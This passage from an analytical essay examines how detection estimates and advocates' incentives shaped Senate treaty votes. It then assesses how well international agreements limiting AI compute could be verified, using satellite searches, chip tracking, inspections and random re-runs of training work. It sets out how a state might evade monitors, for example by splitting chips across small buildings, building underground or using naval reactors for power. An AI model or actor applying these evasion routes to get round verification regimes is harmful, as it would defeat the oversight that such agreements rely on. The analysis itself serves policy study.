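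Senators voting on the same treaty could all attend the same secret briefings, so differences in the evidence cannot explain much of the split between them. Jeong used a statistical model to predict the votes of 94 senators on the test ban and 97 on New START. In both cases, the best predictor was a score that places senators on a scale from liberal to conservative based on all their votes. Membership of the Foreign Relations Committee, which might have given some senators extra information, did not clearly predict votes on New START.

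Jeong also estimated opinion on New START in each state, using national polls of 2,809 people. Support ranged from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Senators from states with more support were more likely to vote yes, but state opinion did not help predict votes once the model included the senator's ideology. Jeong concluded that voters influence treaties indirectly, by electing senators who think as they do.

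However, the ideology score partly measures party loyalty, because party leaders influence the votes that go into it. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that ideology alone does not fully explain opposition to New START, and that polarization and elections explain more. Obama scheduled the vote for after the November 2010 elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty, even though Russian warheads were no easier to count than before the elections.

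Party opposition can defeat a treaty even when nobody is worried about detecting cheating. In 2012 the Senate rejected a treaty on the rights of disabled people. LegBranch's *Did Strategic Disagreement Kill the Disability Treaty?* used a 1989 vote to predict senators' votes on the treaty and found that 11 Republicans voted no when their ideology predicted yes. The 1989 vote is an old baseline, and the prediction left out 13 newer senators, but 11 votes were more than enough to defeat the treaty.

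The timing of the 1999 test ban debate also suggests that many positions came first. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Senator Jon Kyl said that by 14 September, 34 senators had agreed to vote against the treaty, enough to block it. This was before the October hearings and more than two weeks before newspapers reported the CIA's doubts about monitoring small Russian tests. The senators may have considered evidence earlier, since opponents had been sending them briefing books, but what they heard in October cannot explain why they first opposed the treaty.

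Lott said afterwards that the vote "was not about politics". Kimball (1999) disagreed in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*. Kimball supported the treaty, but the facts he reports about the vote's timing are telling regardless. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. The Senate had only 45 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans signed. The next day all 55 Republicans voted to go ahead, so at least 17 followed their party on timing against a preference they had just put in writing. They may still have sincerely thought the treaty was a bad one.

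There is also evidence that new information can affect support for a treaty. In August 1979, news broke that a Soviet brigade had been in Cuba since the 1962 missile crisis. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who found that the apparent intelligence failure drew attention to verification and slowed SALT II's momentum. Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted that month. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with how well American satellites could count silos, did more damage to the treaty.

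On balance, the votes suggest that most senators' positions depended more on party and general outlook than on detection estimates. The estimates seem to have mattered mainly to a few undecided senators, such as John Glenn in 1979. Those few can decide the outcome, because 34 votes are enough to block a treaty.

### What votes and surveys cannot show

Two conservative senators might vote against a treaty with Russia and give the same speech for different reasons. One distrusts Moscow and honestly believes that it would cheat unnoticed, while the other has no opinion about Moscow and wants to deny the president a victory. If they have the same ideology score and the same voting record, no analysis of votes can tell them apart. Kreps and colleagues found the same problem in their theoretical model of ratification, in which every partisan senator has a more hawkish counterpart who behaves identically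 without partisan motives.

Surveys of the public have other limits. In a December 2010 Pew poll, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about New START. In the CNN polls that Jeong used, the question was whether the Senate should approve a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons. It didn't mention verification, so the answers don't show what people thought about detection. Republican support for the treaty fell from 59 to 50 percent after Kyl publicly doubted that the Senate could finish with it that year, a possible sign that voters follow their leaders, but Jeong could not distinguish the drop from chance.

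A survey experiment could isolate the effect of an estimate by describing the same treaty to everyone but giving randomly chosen groups different detection figures. This would show whether the figure changes public opinion. It would be weaker evidence about senators, who have to deal with party leaders, donors and colleagues.

### What each supplier of estimates stands to gain

The administration has usually spent years negotiating the treaty, and a defeat would embarrass it at home and abroad, so it has a strong incentive to describe monitoring as good enough. An administration without a treaty to defend can be vaguer about verification. In the mid-1980s, *Politics of verification* noted that the Reagan administration had not yet needed to define its position on verification carefully, because it was mostly complaining about unfair terms and Soviet violations. Nitze defined "effective" verification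 a week after Reagan signed a treaty that would have to meet that definition.

Opponents need only raise enough doubt to hold a third of the Senate, which they can do without an estimate of their own. They can choose any evasion scenario, and supporters have to answer every one. A short debate helps opponents because it leaves supporters less time to respond. The Arms Control Association argued that supporters in the 1999 debate could not effectively rebut opponents' claims in the 12 days they had.

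Intelligence analysts can expect more blame for missing a violation than for raising a false alarm. If, say, they expect nine times as much, they will minimise blame by raising the alarm whenever they think the chance of a violation exceeds 10 percent, even though an alarm raised at 10 percent will be false nine times out of ten. The Air Force panel that applied only half the bias correction to Soviet nuclear tests made a similar choice. Agencies also have reason to understate what they can monitor, both to avoid blame and to get more money for satellites. Despite these incentives, an estimate can still be too low, as the CIA's first count of SS-20 missiles was.

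A treaty generally needs the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can trade that support for weapons. An anonymous Pentagon official wrote in 1979 that the chiefs used SALT II as a "tacit lever" to strengthen American defences. But presidents choose the chiefs and can appoint people who already agree with them.

The weapons laboratories have a stake in continued testing, but they may also gain from a ban. To compensate for the loss of testing, the government promised them expensive new equipment, including powerful computers and a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility. The Arms Control Association thought the laboratories stressed the difficulty of maintaining warheads without tests partly to get as much money as possible from Congress. If so, their directors had a reason to call the task hard but not impossible. In 1999, the day after their testimony alarmed some senators, the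 directors wrote that they were confident they could maintain the warheads without tests if they had full and sustained funding.

Seismologists have interests too, because a test ban brings funding for their instruments. The United States contributed $20 million to the test ban organisation in 1999, according to Kimball. A scientist who helped build a monitoring network is likely to want to say that it works, although asking for more stations means saying that it could work better. Seismologists also publish much of their data, which makes exaggeration easier to catch.

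### When a claim costs nothing to make

Senators know about these interests, which changes what they can learn from a claim. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of *cheap talk*, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. In their model, the speaker knows the true value of something and wants the listener, who doesn't know it, to believe a somewhat different value.

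Suppose an official knows the true chance of detecting a violation. Senators think any figure from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and the official wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If senators believed exact figures, an official who knew the chance was 50 percent would say 60. Senators who expected this would subtract 10, so the official would say 70, and before long senators could learn nothing from exact figures.

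A vaguer statement can still be believable. Suppose the official says "low" when the chance is below 30 percent and "high" when it is above. Senators assume the middle of the range, which is 15 percent for "low" and 65 for "high." If the true chance is 20 percent, the official wants senators to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so "low" is the better answer. If the true chance is 40 percent, the official wants them to believe 50, which is closer to 65, so "high" is better. The official therefore has no reason to lie. The line has to be at 30 because an official who knows the chance is exactly 30 percent wants senators to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

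In this example, senators can learn only "low" or "high" from the official. If the official wanted to add 25 points or more, they would learn nothing, because the official would say "high" whatever the truth. Senators should therefore trust a precise percentage from an official with a stake in the outcome less than a rough grade, unless they can check how the official calculated the percentage.

### Why a hawk's signature says more

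A president's decision to sign a treaty can tell senators more than a speech about it, depending on who the president is. Kreps and colleagues explain why with a formula for how a politician values military effort:

value = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and *f* is the other country's share. The first part of the formula is what remains to spend at home. The second is what the United States gains in international disputes by being strong relative to its rival. *g* measures how much a politician cares about those gains, so hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

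Suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty requires both to cut to 0.20. A country that cheats keeps spending 0.25. The table applies the formula to an invented hawk (*g* = 1.44) and an invented dove (*g* = 0.64).

| | No treaty | Treaty, and the other side complies | Treaty, and the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

A hawkish president is better off with the treaty only if the other side complies, so senators can infer from his signature that he expects compliance. They cannot infer this from a dovish president's signature, because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway and is better off with the treaty even if the other side cheats. Senators can therefore doubt Carter's assurances more than Nixon's without believing that Carter would lie.

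A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Few senators had time to master SALT II, and Lawton Chiles of Florida said that in such cases "you look around for somebody you can trust". In January 1979 Carter's aides hoped Sam Nunn would be that person. Nunn had concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, and Carter had requested only 3. Carter resisted for months and then announced about 4 percent, two weeks before the invasion of Afghanistan. Nixon had also promised new weapons to win support for SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger said these were things they were "determined to do anyway". Obama won support for New START with a major programme to modernise American nuclear weapons.

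A bigger defence budget does not help satellites find Soviet missiles, so if it could win Nunn's vote, detection was probably not his main objection. But the extra money could have made undetected cheating less dangerous, so Nunn could consistently have judged the same monitoring adequate only with that money.

Other senators can learn something from an endorsement even if they know the president made concessions to get it. In the model, a hawkish senator who knows a treaty is unsafe demands larger concessions to support it than one who knows it is safe, so an endorsement won with modest concessions is reassuring. In practice, it is hard to say what concessions would have been modest for Nunn.

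### Two true figures from the same table

Advocates can mislead without lying by choosing which facts to mention. In the 1999 debate, Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 Livermore report that a third of the American weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to fix problems after deployment. The Arms Control Association answered with a 1996 study by all three weapons laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had discovered less than 1 percent of some 830 defects in stockpiled weapons. The figures give opposite impressions of how much testing mattered, but both can be true because one is a share of designs and the other a share of individual defects, and a problem that needed a test to fix may have been found another way.

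Detection figures can be treated the same way. Suppose a classified study contains this table, which shows the chances of detecting one hidden nuclear test within a month (the figures here are invented).

| Evasion scenario | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, undisguised | 95% |
| 1 kiloton in a small cavity | 70% |
| 1 kiloton in a large cavity | 35% |
| 0.1 kilotons in a large cavity | 10% |

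A supporter and an opponent who have both read the table may each truthfully quote a different row. The supporter says that the United States would detect a test 95 percent of the time, and the opponent says 10 percent.

A senator who has not seen the table can still learn from the figures the advocates quote, provided that both have to speak and each picks the most helpful figure. The supporter would have quoted anything higher than 95 percent, and the opponent anything lower than 10, so the other two figures must lie in between. If the supporter's figure were only 60 percent, the senator would know that nothing in the table was higher. Hearing only the supporter, the senator would know the highest figure but not how low the others were.

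Even with both figures, the senator knows little about the middle of the table, and the average of the four could be anywhere from 31 to 74 percent. Because a government that wanted to cheat would choose its method, the average matters less than whether that government could dig the large cavity and whether it would learn anything useful from a 0.1-kiloton test.

The senator could also ask the supporter directly about the large cavity. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why a refusal to answer can be revealing if the listener can check any answer given. Suppose the senator thinks the figure is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80 percent, and knows that the supporter has it. A supporter whose figure is 80 will say so. The senator will then take silence to mean 20 or 50, which averages 35, so a supporter whose figure is 50 will do better by speaking too. That leaves only 20, so the senator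 can infer that a silent supporter's figure is 20.

This reasoning fails when the figure might be classified. Suppose the figure has an even chance of being classified, regardless of its value, and the senator cannot tell whether it is. A supporter with a 20 can now keep quiet and let the senator assume that the rules forbid an answer. On these numbers, silence is due to classification three times out of four, and the senator should infer a figure of about 43 percent from it. That is too high for the supporter with a 20 and too low for an honest official with an 80, who cannot correct it because the figure is classified.

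Secrecy also weakens the comparison between the two advocates. If the supporter's best public figure is 60 percent, the best classified figure may be 95, and if the opponent's worst public figure is 35, the worst classified figure may be 10. An administration has more control over what stays secret because it can declassify a helpful figure, whereas Garn could only complain that officials had done so. A senator should therefore be more suspicious when the administration says it cannot answer than when an opponent does.

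### Pressure on analysts

In discussing these examples, we have assumed that an honest estimate exists somewhere. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner studied how leaders interfere with intelligence estimates. He argued that they are most likely to do so after publicly committing to a policy that faces strong opposition at home.

Once a president has signed a treaty and promised that it is verifiable, changing course is embarrassing. His own assurances persuade few doubters, but an intelligence agency's estimate looks independent and might persuade more. He can ignore an estimate that contradicts him if it stays secret, but if senators will see it, he has a reason to want it changed. The reported attempt to make Perroots lower his SS-20 estimate would fit this pattern, if it happened.

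A leader can shape estimates through hints or appointments, without giving an order. Shortly after the Senate approved SALT I, the Nixon administration carried out what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to placate hawks. The officials who remained and the new appointees may have needed no further instructions. The pressure in this case favoured scepticism about arms control. When agencies disagree, a president can also pick the conclusion he prefers, as Reagan did when he broke the tie over Soviet compliance with the threshold test ban.

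Pressure is hard to prove because an agency may also revise an estimate for good reasons, such as new evidence. But even the suspicion of pressure makes estimates less useful. Suppose an agency correctly calls 80 percent of verifiable treaties verifiable, but also mistakenly calls 20 percent of unverifiable ones verifiable. A senator who initially thinks a treaty is equally likely to be verifiable or unverifiable should be 80 percent sure it is verifiable after a favourable finding. If pressure reverses half of the agency's unfavourable findings, the senator should be only 60 percent sure. A senator who wrongly suspects such pressure will discount an honest estimate by just as much.

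### Honest disagreement

People can disagree about a treaty without any of this. Suppose two senators agree that approving a treaty is worth 10 points to the United States, that undetected cheating would cost it 100, and that the chance of detecting cheating is 60 percent. To keep the sum simple, assume that cheating does no harm if the United States detects it. One senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side will cheat, and the other thinks 40 percent. Their expected losses are

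0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4

0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16.

The trusting senator should vote for the treaty and the distrustful one against it, although they accept the same detection estimate. The distrustful senator would change sides if the chance of detection rose above 75 percent, or if undetected cheating meant a loss of only 50 points. Robert Gates offered roughly the second reason in 2010, when he argued that American submarines would survive however many warheads Russia hid.

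The trusting senator would vote for this treaty at any chance of detection above zero, so a poor seismic report would not change that senator's vote. An unchanged vote after new evidence therefore does not prove that a senator was only pretending to care about detection.

Views about the other country can also legitimately affect some estimates. Nobody could estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had hidden without some idea of how likely it was to hide any. An analyst who distrusted Moscow should have given a higher number than one who didn't, even if both had seen the same photographs.

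This defence does not cover every disagreement. Honest differences about Russia cannot explain a partisan split over a technical question, such as how much a cavity in salt muffles an explosion. But many senators may simply have believed the figures their own side gave them. Richard Lugar told the Senate in 1999 that "many senators know little about this treaty", and such senators had no obvious reason to doubt Lott's figure of 70 kilotons.

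## What detection claims are made about AI agreements, and which way would incentives push them?

No president has sent the Senate an agreement that limits artificial intelligence, so senators have no official monitoring estimate to argue over. The estimates so far come mostly from researchers, many of whom want such an agreement. The researchers' hardest problem resembles the one the Senate faced in 1988, when nobody could be sure how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had left off its list.

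### What would count as a violation?

Most proposals would limit *compute*, the processing power used to build and run AI systems. Companies train their most advanced systems by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town, so they are easier to monitor than ideas. Another reason to limit compute, given by UN advisers in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that developers of advanced AI cannot do without it.

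*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the size of training runs, track chips and monitor their use. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or makes the agreement harder to verify. A country could break it by exceeding the training cap in a declared data centre, by hiding chips or data centres from monitors (covert compute), or by continuing the banned research. Other agreements might ban particular uses of AI, such as in some weapons.

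Some of these violations would be much easier to detect than others. Harack and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that verifying rules for data centres "appears to be possible within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, partly for political reasons. Research is also hard to monitor, because two people can discuss an algorithm without leaving any evidence visible to satellites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to monitor research, ranked by "an informal assessment" of their costs and benefits.

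Even for training runs, the proposals differ on how large a run must be to count as a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict cap. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations in a training run), so the loosest is a thousand times the strictest. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each cap. It counts chips in H100 equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations per second, and the table assumes that training uses 40 percent of that speed.

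| Cap | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the strictest cap in a month but in practice would never break the loosest. Anyone who claims that monitors would probably detect a violation therefore has to specify the cap. Some proposals would also monitor or license much smaller installations. Scher and colleagues would start at 16 H100s, which fit in a single rack.

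### What researchers have measured

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

Cooling equipment helps explain the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building that size. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

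The test does not show how likely the program is to find a hidden data centre, because the data centres in the test were not disguised. It also does not measure false alarms, which a search has to avoid. If a program wrongly flagged one in every thousand buildings and a country had a million candidate buildings, analysts would have 1,000 innocent buildings to investigate. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but they don't publish their results.

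Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so that figure is not a detection rate either. It acknowledged that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

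Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is useful, but a cluster of a million chips would be a hundred times the size of the smallest data centre that Clymer's program could reliably find.

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of whether investigators notice hidden compute. Smugglers have evaded US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000.

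Public evidence accounts for about 45 percent of the smuggled compute if the median is right, 19 percent if the upper figure is right, and nearly all of it if the lower figure is right. Detection might be better under a treaty, since China would have agreed to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But public evidence that a chip was smuggled may appear years later and may not show where the chip is now.

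### What researchers have guessed

Estimates for deliberately hidden sites rely much more on judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 "cannot be ruled out". They give no probability for this.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The group estimated how much compute China could secretly divert if it began a year before the deal and acted competently. A comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence. Another comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

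This estimate is for the amount China could hide "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". It doesn't include a probability of detection, and the United States might have ambiguous evidence of a much smaller diversion. The median also doesn't account for the chance that the United States would find the project later. The group acknowledges its uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Their estimate is still definite enough for critics to dispute, unlike the phrase "cannot be ruled out".

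In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a country could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts needed, and seawater would cool them. Satellites probably would not detect the heat except in calm, shallow water.

Repairs would be the main problem at an underwater site. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault about every half hour, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule. Building the site would also require shipyards and cable-laying ships, of which there are only about 60 in the world. The researchers concluded that underwater sites were "a comparatively unlikely evasion route", and that a cheat would do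 better underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

This is good evidence about the seabed but weak evidence about other hiding places. Underground sites would avoid most of the repair problem. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other facilities. They also noted that naval nuclear reactors can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government might therefore power 100,000 H100s, which they estimated would need about 130 megawatts, without connecting them to the grid.

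A few claims that cheating would be detected depend on the cheater needing too many accomplices to keep it secret. The Plan A team estimated that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many devices. That seems right, though the percentage would fall if consumer devices became more powerful or training needed less compute.

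### Checks inside declared data centres

Researchers are more confident about declared data centres, because inspectors can choose what to examine there. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory and re-running parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match. Baker drew lessons from nuclear verification the same year. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Baker stressed quick detection and rules that governments could update as the technology changed.

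*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposed six layers of verification. Some use security features on the chips. Others use separate equipment, such as network taps and sensors that measure power use, or rely on people, including whistleblowers. If a cheat evades one layer, another may still detect the cheating, unless the same trick works on both.

Random checks can catch a small amount of cheating without inspectors having to guess where it is. Suppose a company secretly devotes 1 percent of a data centre's work to a banned training run. If inspectors re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and can always recognise a false record, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

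If inspectors re-run a piece of work and the result doesn't match the original, that does not prove anyone cheated. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a random hardware error can look like evasion. Suppose inspectors re-run 10,000 pieces of work a year and one in a thousand fails to match because of such errors. An honest country would produce about ten mismatches a year, and a dishonest one could blame a few more on the same errors. As with small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya, detecting an anomaly would be easier than identifying its cause.

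Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors, cameras and other checks could control declared facilities, because governments could shut down any facility that still worried them. But they considered only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably what senators would ask about first. Inspecting declared sites also cannot reveal undeclared ones. INF inspectors, for example, missed the SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

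### One hidden site or ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American intelligence has a 20 percent chance of finding any one hidden data centre within a year. If China has ten and the chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

If China has only one, and a search is equally likely to succeed at any time, the chance of finding it within three months is

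1 − 0.8^0.25 ≈ 0.05.

The same surveillance therefore supports a claim of either an 89 percent or a 5 percent chance of detection. The higher figure is relevant to someone who wants to know whether China is complying at all, and the lower one to someone who fears that a single site could do serious damage in three months.

The cheat also decides how many sites to use. Suppose a building with 10,000 chips has a 60 percent chance of being found within a year. Splitting the chips evenly among ten buildings helps the cheat if each building has less than about a 9 percent chance of being found, because at 9 percent each, the chance that at least one is found is about 60 percent. Clymer's results suggest that detection gets much harder at around 1,000 chips per building. Training across several sites has usually taken longer, but engineers are finding ways to do it over slower connections.

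Finding one of the ten sites might not stop the project, since the other nine would keep running. But all ten may have got their chips from the same smuggler, who could lead investigators to the rest. In that case the detections would not be independent, and the chance of finding one site would be a poor basis for estimating the chance of finding all ten.

Gan estimated how long a government would have to respond. In his model, two countries pause AI development, but the number of chips in each keeps growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster the country that is behind can catch up if it secretly resumes. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. At the 20 percent annual rate in the example above, the chance of finding one hidden site in time would drop from 20 percent to about 10 percent, even with equally good surveillance.

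In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when both countries would have to spend more on monitoring than they gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. Plan A calls for a five-year pause. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed rate of progress, so they are not forecasts, but the model shows why a detection estimate made at signing may not stay true.

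### Would a hidden chip become more dangerous with age?

Nitze argued in 1987 that hidden missiles would lose their military value because the Soviet Union could not test them. Hidden chips could instead gain value, even though chips wear out, because better algorithms would let their owner do more with the same number of chips and without building a new data centre.

Suppose a system that could upset the military balance takes 100,000 H100s to train in a year, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by two thirds each year (an invented rate). After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, and after three about 3,700. A country that hid 10,000 chips before signing would have too few at first but enough soon after the second year, so its violation would become militarily significant even if it acquired no more chips.

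New chips would make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart report that the computing chips can do per watt is growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that now takes 130 megawatts would take about 12 megawatts in five years, close to the smallest data centre that Clymer's program reliably found. If algorithms also kept improving at the hypothetical rate, the power needed would fall to about 6 megawatts in two years.

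Governments could lower the agreement's limits to keep up. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searching for hidden capacity becomes "intractable" as limits fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and are far more numerous. They cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think the other tasks, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, would remain more feasible at lower limits.

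The Plan A team would instead let the amount of lawful compute grow while strictly limiting research on algorithms. A hidden project could then copy any algorithms that leaked but would have only a small share of the world's chips. That makes sense if the concern is the hidden project overtaking everyone else, but it is less reassuring if the project only has to reach a fixed dangerous capability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon. A commenter on the team's post also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the banned algorithms.

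A country with more lawful chips also has more computing power to misuse if it openly abandons the deal. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls this extra compute "dry tinder". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. Senators had a similar disagreement over New START, when critics worried less about hidden warheads than about the spare ones Russia could legally keep.

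"Militarily significant" would therefore need a more specific meaning for AI than it had for missiles. A senator would need to know what the hidden chips could produce, by what date, and how far ahead of everyone else that would be. Satellites could not show any of this, and AI researchers disagree about it.

### Who says that AI agreements cannot be verified?

The most prominent objections to slowing AI development in 2026 were not about detection. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and urged the United States to seek international limits with China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which draws on a *Washington Post* report. Chinese state media called the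 proposal part of an effort to hold back China's AI industry. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. No senior official or company leader is known to have argued that year that an agreement would fail because nobody could detect cheating.

Researchers have come closer to that view. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if monitors cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They still support controlling chips, and they think that if new chips were tracked, monitors would only have to search for those hidden before the agreement began. Their argument is strongest against an agreement with very low limits and much weaker against one that covers only the largest data centres.

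Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, accepts that the United States and China will never trust each other. But she argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could still work if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also holding back. Her standard is close to Nitze's and leaves open the same question of how much confidence is enough.

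Governments have so far agreed to very little that anyone could verify. In late September, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. A former official who had negotiated security agreements with companies complained in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the text says what companies "should" do and not what they will do, wording he called "unfalsifiable". No monitoring could catch a company violating a statement about what it believes it should do.

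The United States and China have also agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and the United States has proposed that the two notify each other of some security incidents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Inspectors would need much more access than either country now gives. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies while they train new models. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*) that the current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a lab.

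### What each party stands to gain

The public record shows some of what governments and companies want from an AI agreement. Few of these governments and companies have published a detection estimate, so any account of how their interests would affect one is mostly inference.

Trump has rejected a slowdown. One can infer that his administration has little reason to say that monitoring would work, but would have a strong one if he signed an agreement, as Reagan's officials did in 1987. China's suspicion of American motives is documented, and Beijing might be expected to say that satellites and declarations are enough, so that foreign inspectors need not enter its data centres. Neither government could easily open its most secret projects to the other. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the transparency needed to verify an agreement can itself threaten a country's security.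 A government might therefore call an agreement unverifiable because it objects to the inspections needed to verify it.

The interests of leading AI companies could push detection claims either way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Four months later, the company's chief executive called for pacing. The two positions are compatible because a mutual pause could preserve an American lead. A company that wants such a pause has reason to say that monitors would catch cheating, but the same company could argue for tighter export controls by stressing how easily China might cheat. Limits would also cost it revenue and expose its methods to inspectors. The effect of Anthropic's documented positions on any detection estimate is inferred.

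Companies that are behind also have mixed incentives, though these are all inferred. A pause for everyone would make it harder for them to catch up, so they might exaggerate the risk of cheating to prevent it. But they would benefit from a pause that applied only to the most advanced companies. In Gan's model, a country six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it can keep advancing for a while after the leader stops.

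Chip makers' incentives could push either way. If they resist tracking and limits on sales, as seems likely, they would have reason to say that smuggling is rare, since high estimates strengthen the case for controls. But if an agreement required new chips with built-in monitoring, the companies able to make them would gain a market and might overstate how well the monitoring worked. Nvidia's signing of the White House accord is weak evidence of which way it would lean, because the accord does not bind it to anything.

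Some researchers and start-ups have a documented interest in verification. Under the post about Plan A, a commenter from the start-up Tinfoil wrote that the firm was excited to work on private auditing of AI and to support others building on its product. The AI Futures Project was considering prizes for further research. One can infer that people in this field benefit most from describing verification as possible but unfinished, because nobody funds work on a problem that is hopeless or already solved. The nuclear weapons laboratories had a similar reason to describe maintaining warheads without testing as difficult but achievable. Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that detection gets much harder at small sizes is more persuasive because they work for an organisation that worries about AI causing human extinction and might have preferred a more hopeful answer.

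The researchers also know each other. Teague and colleagues thank Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher for input on their underwater study, and each of the three led other research on verifying AI agreements. Such ties are normal in a small field and do not suggest that anyone misled anyone. But a senator who saw all these researchers agree should not treat their findings as independent, just as the Senate should not have treated the CIA's revised SS-20 estimate as independent of the Soviet declaration.

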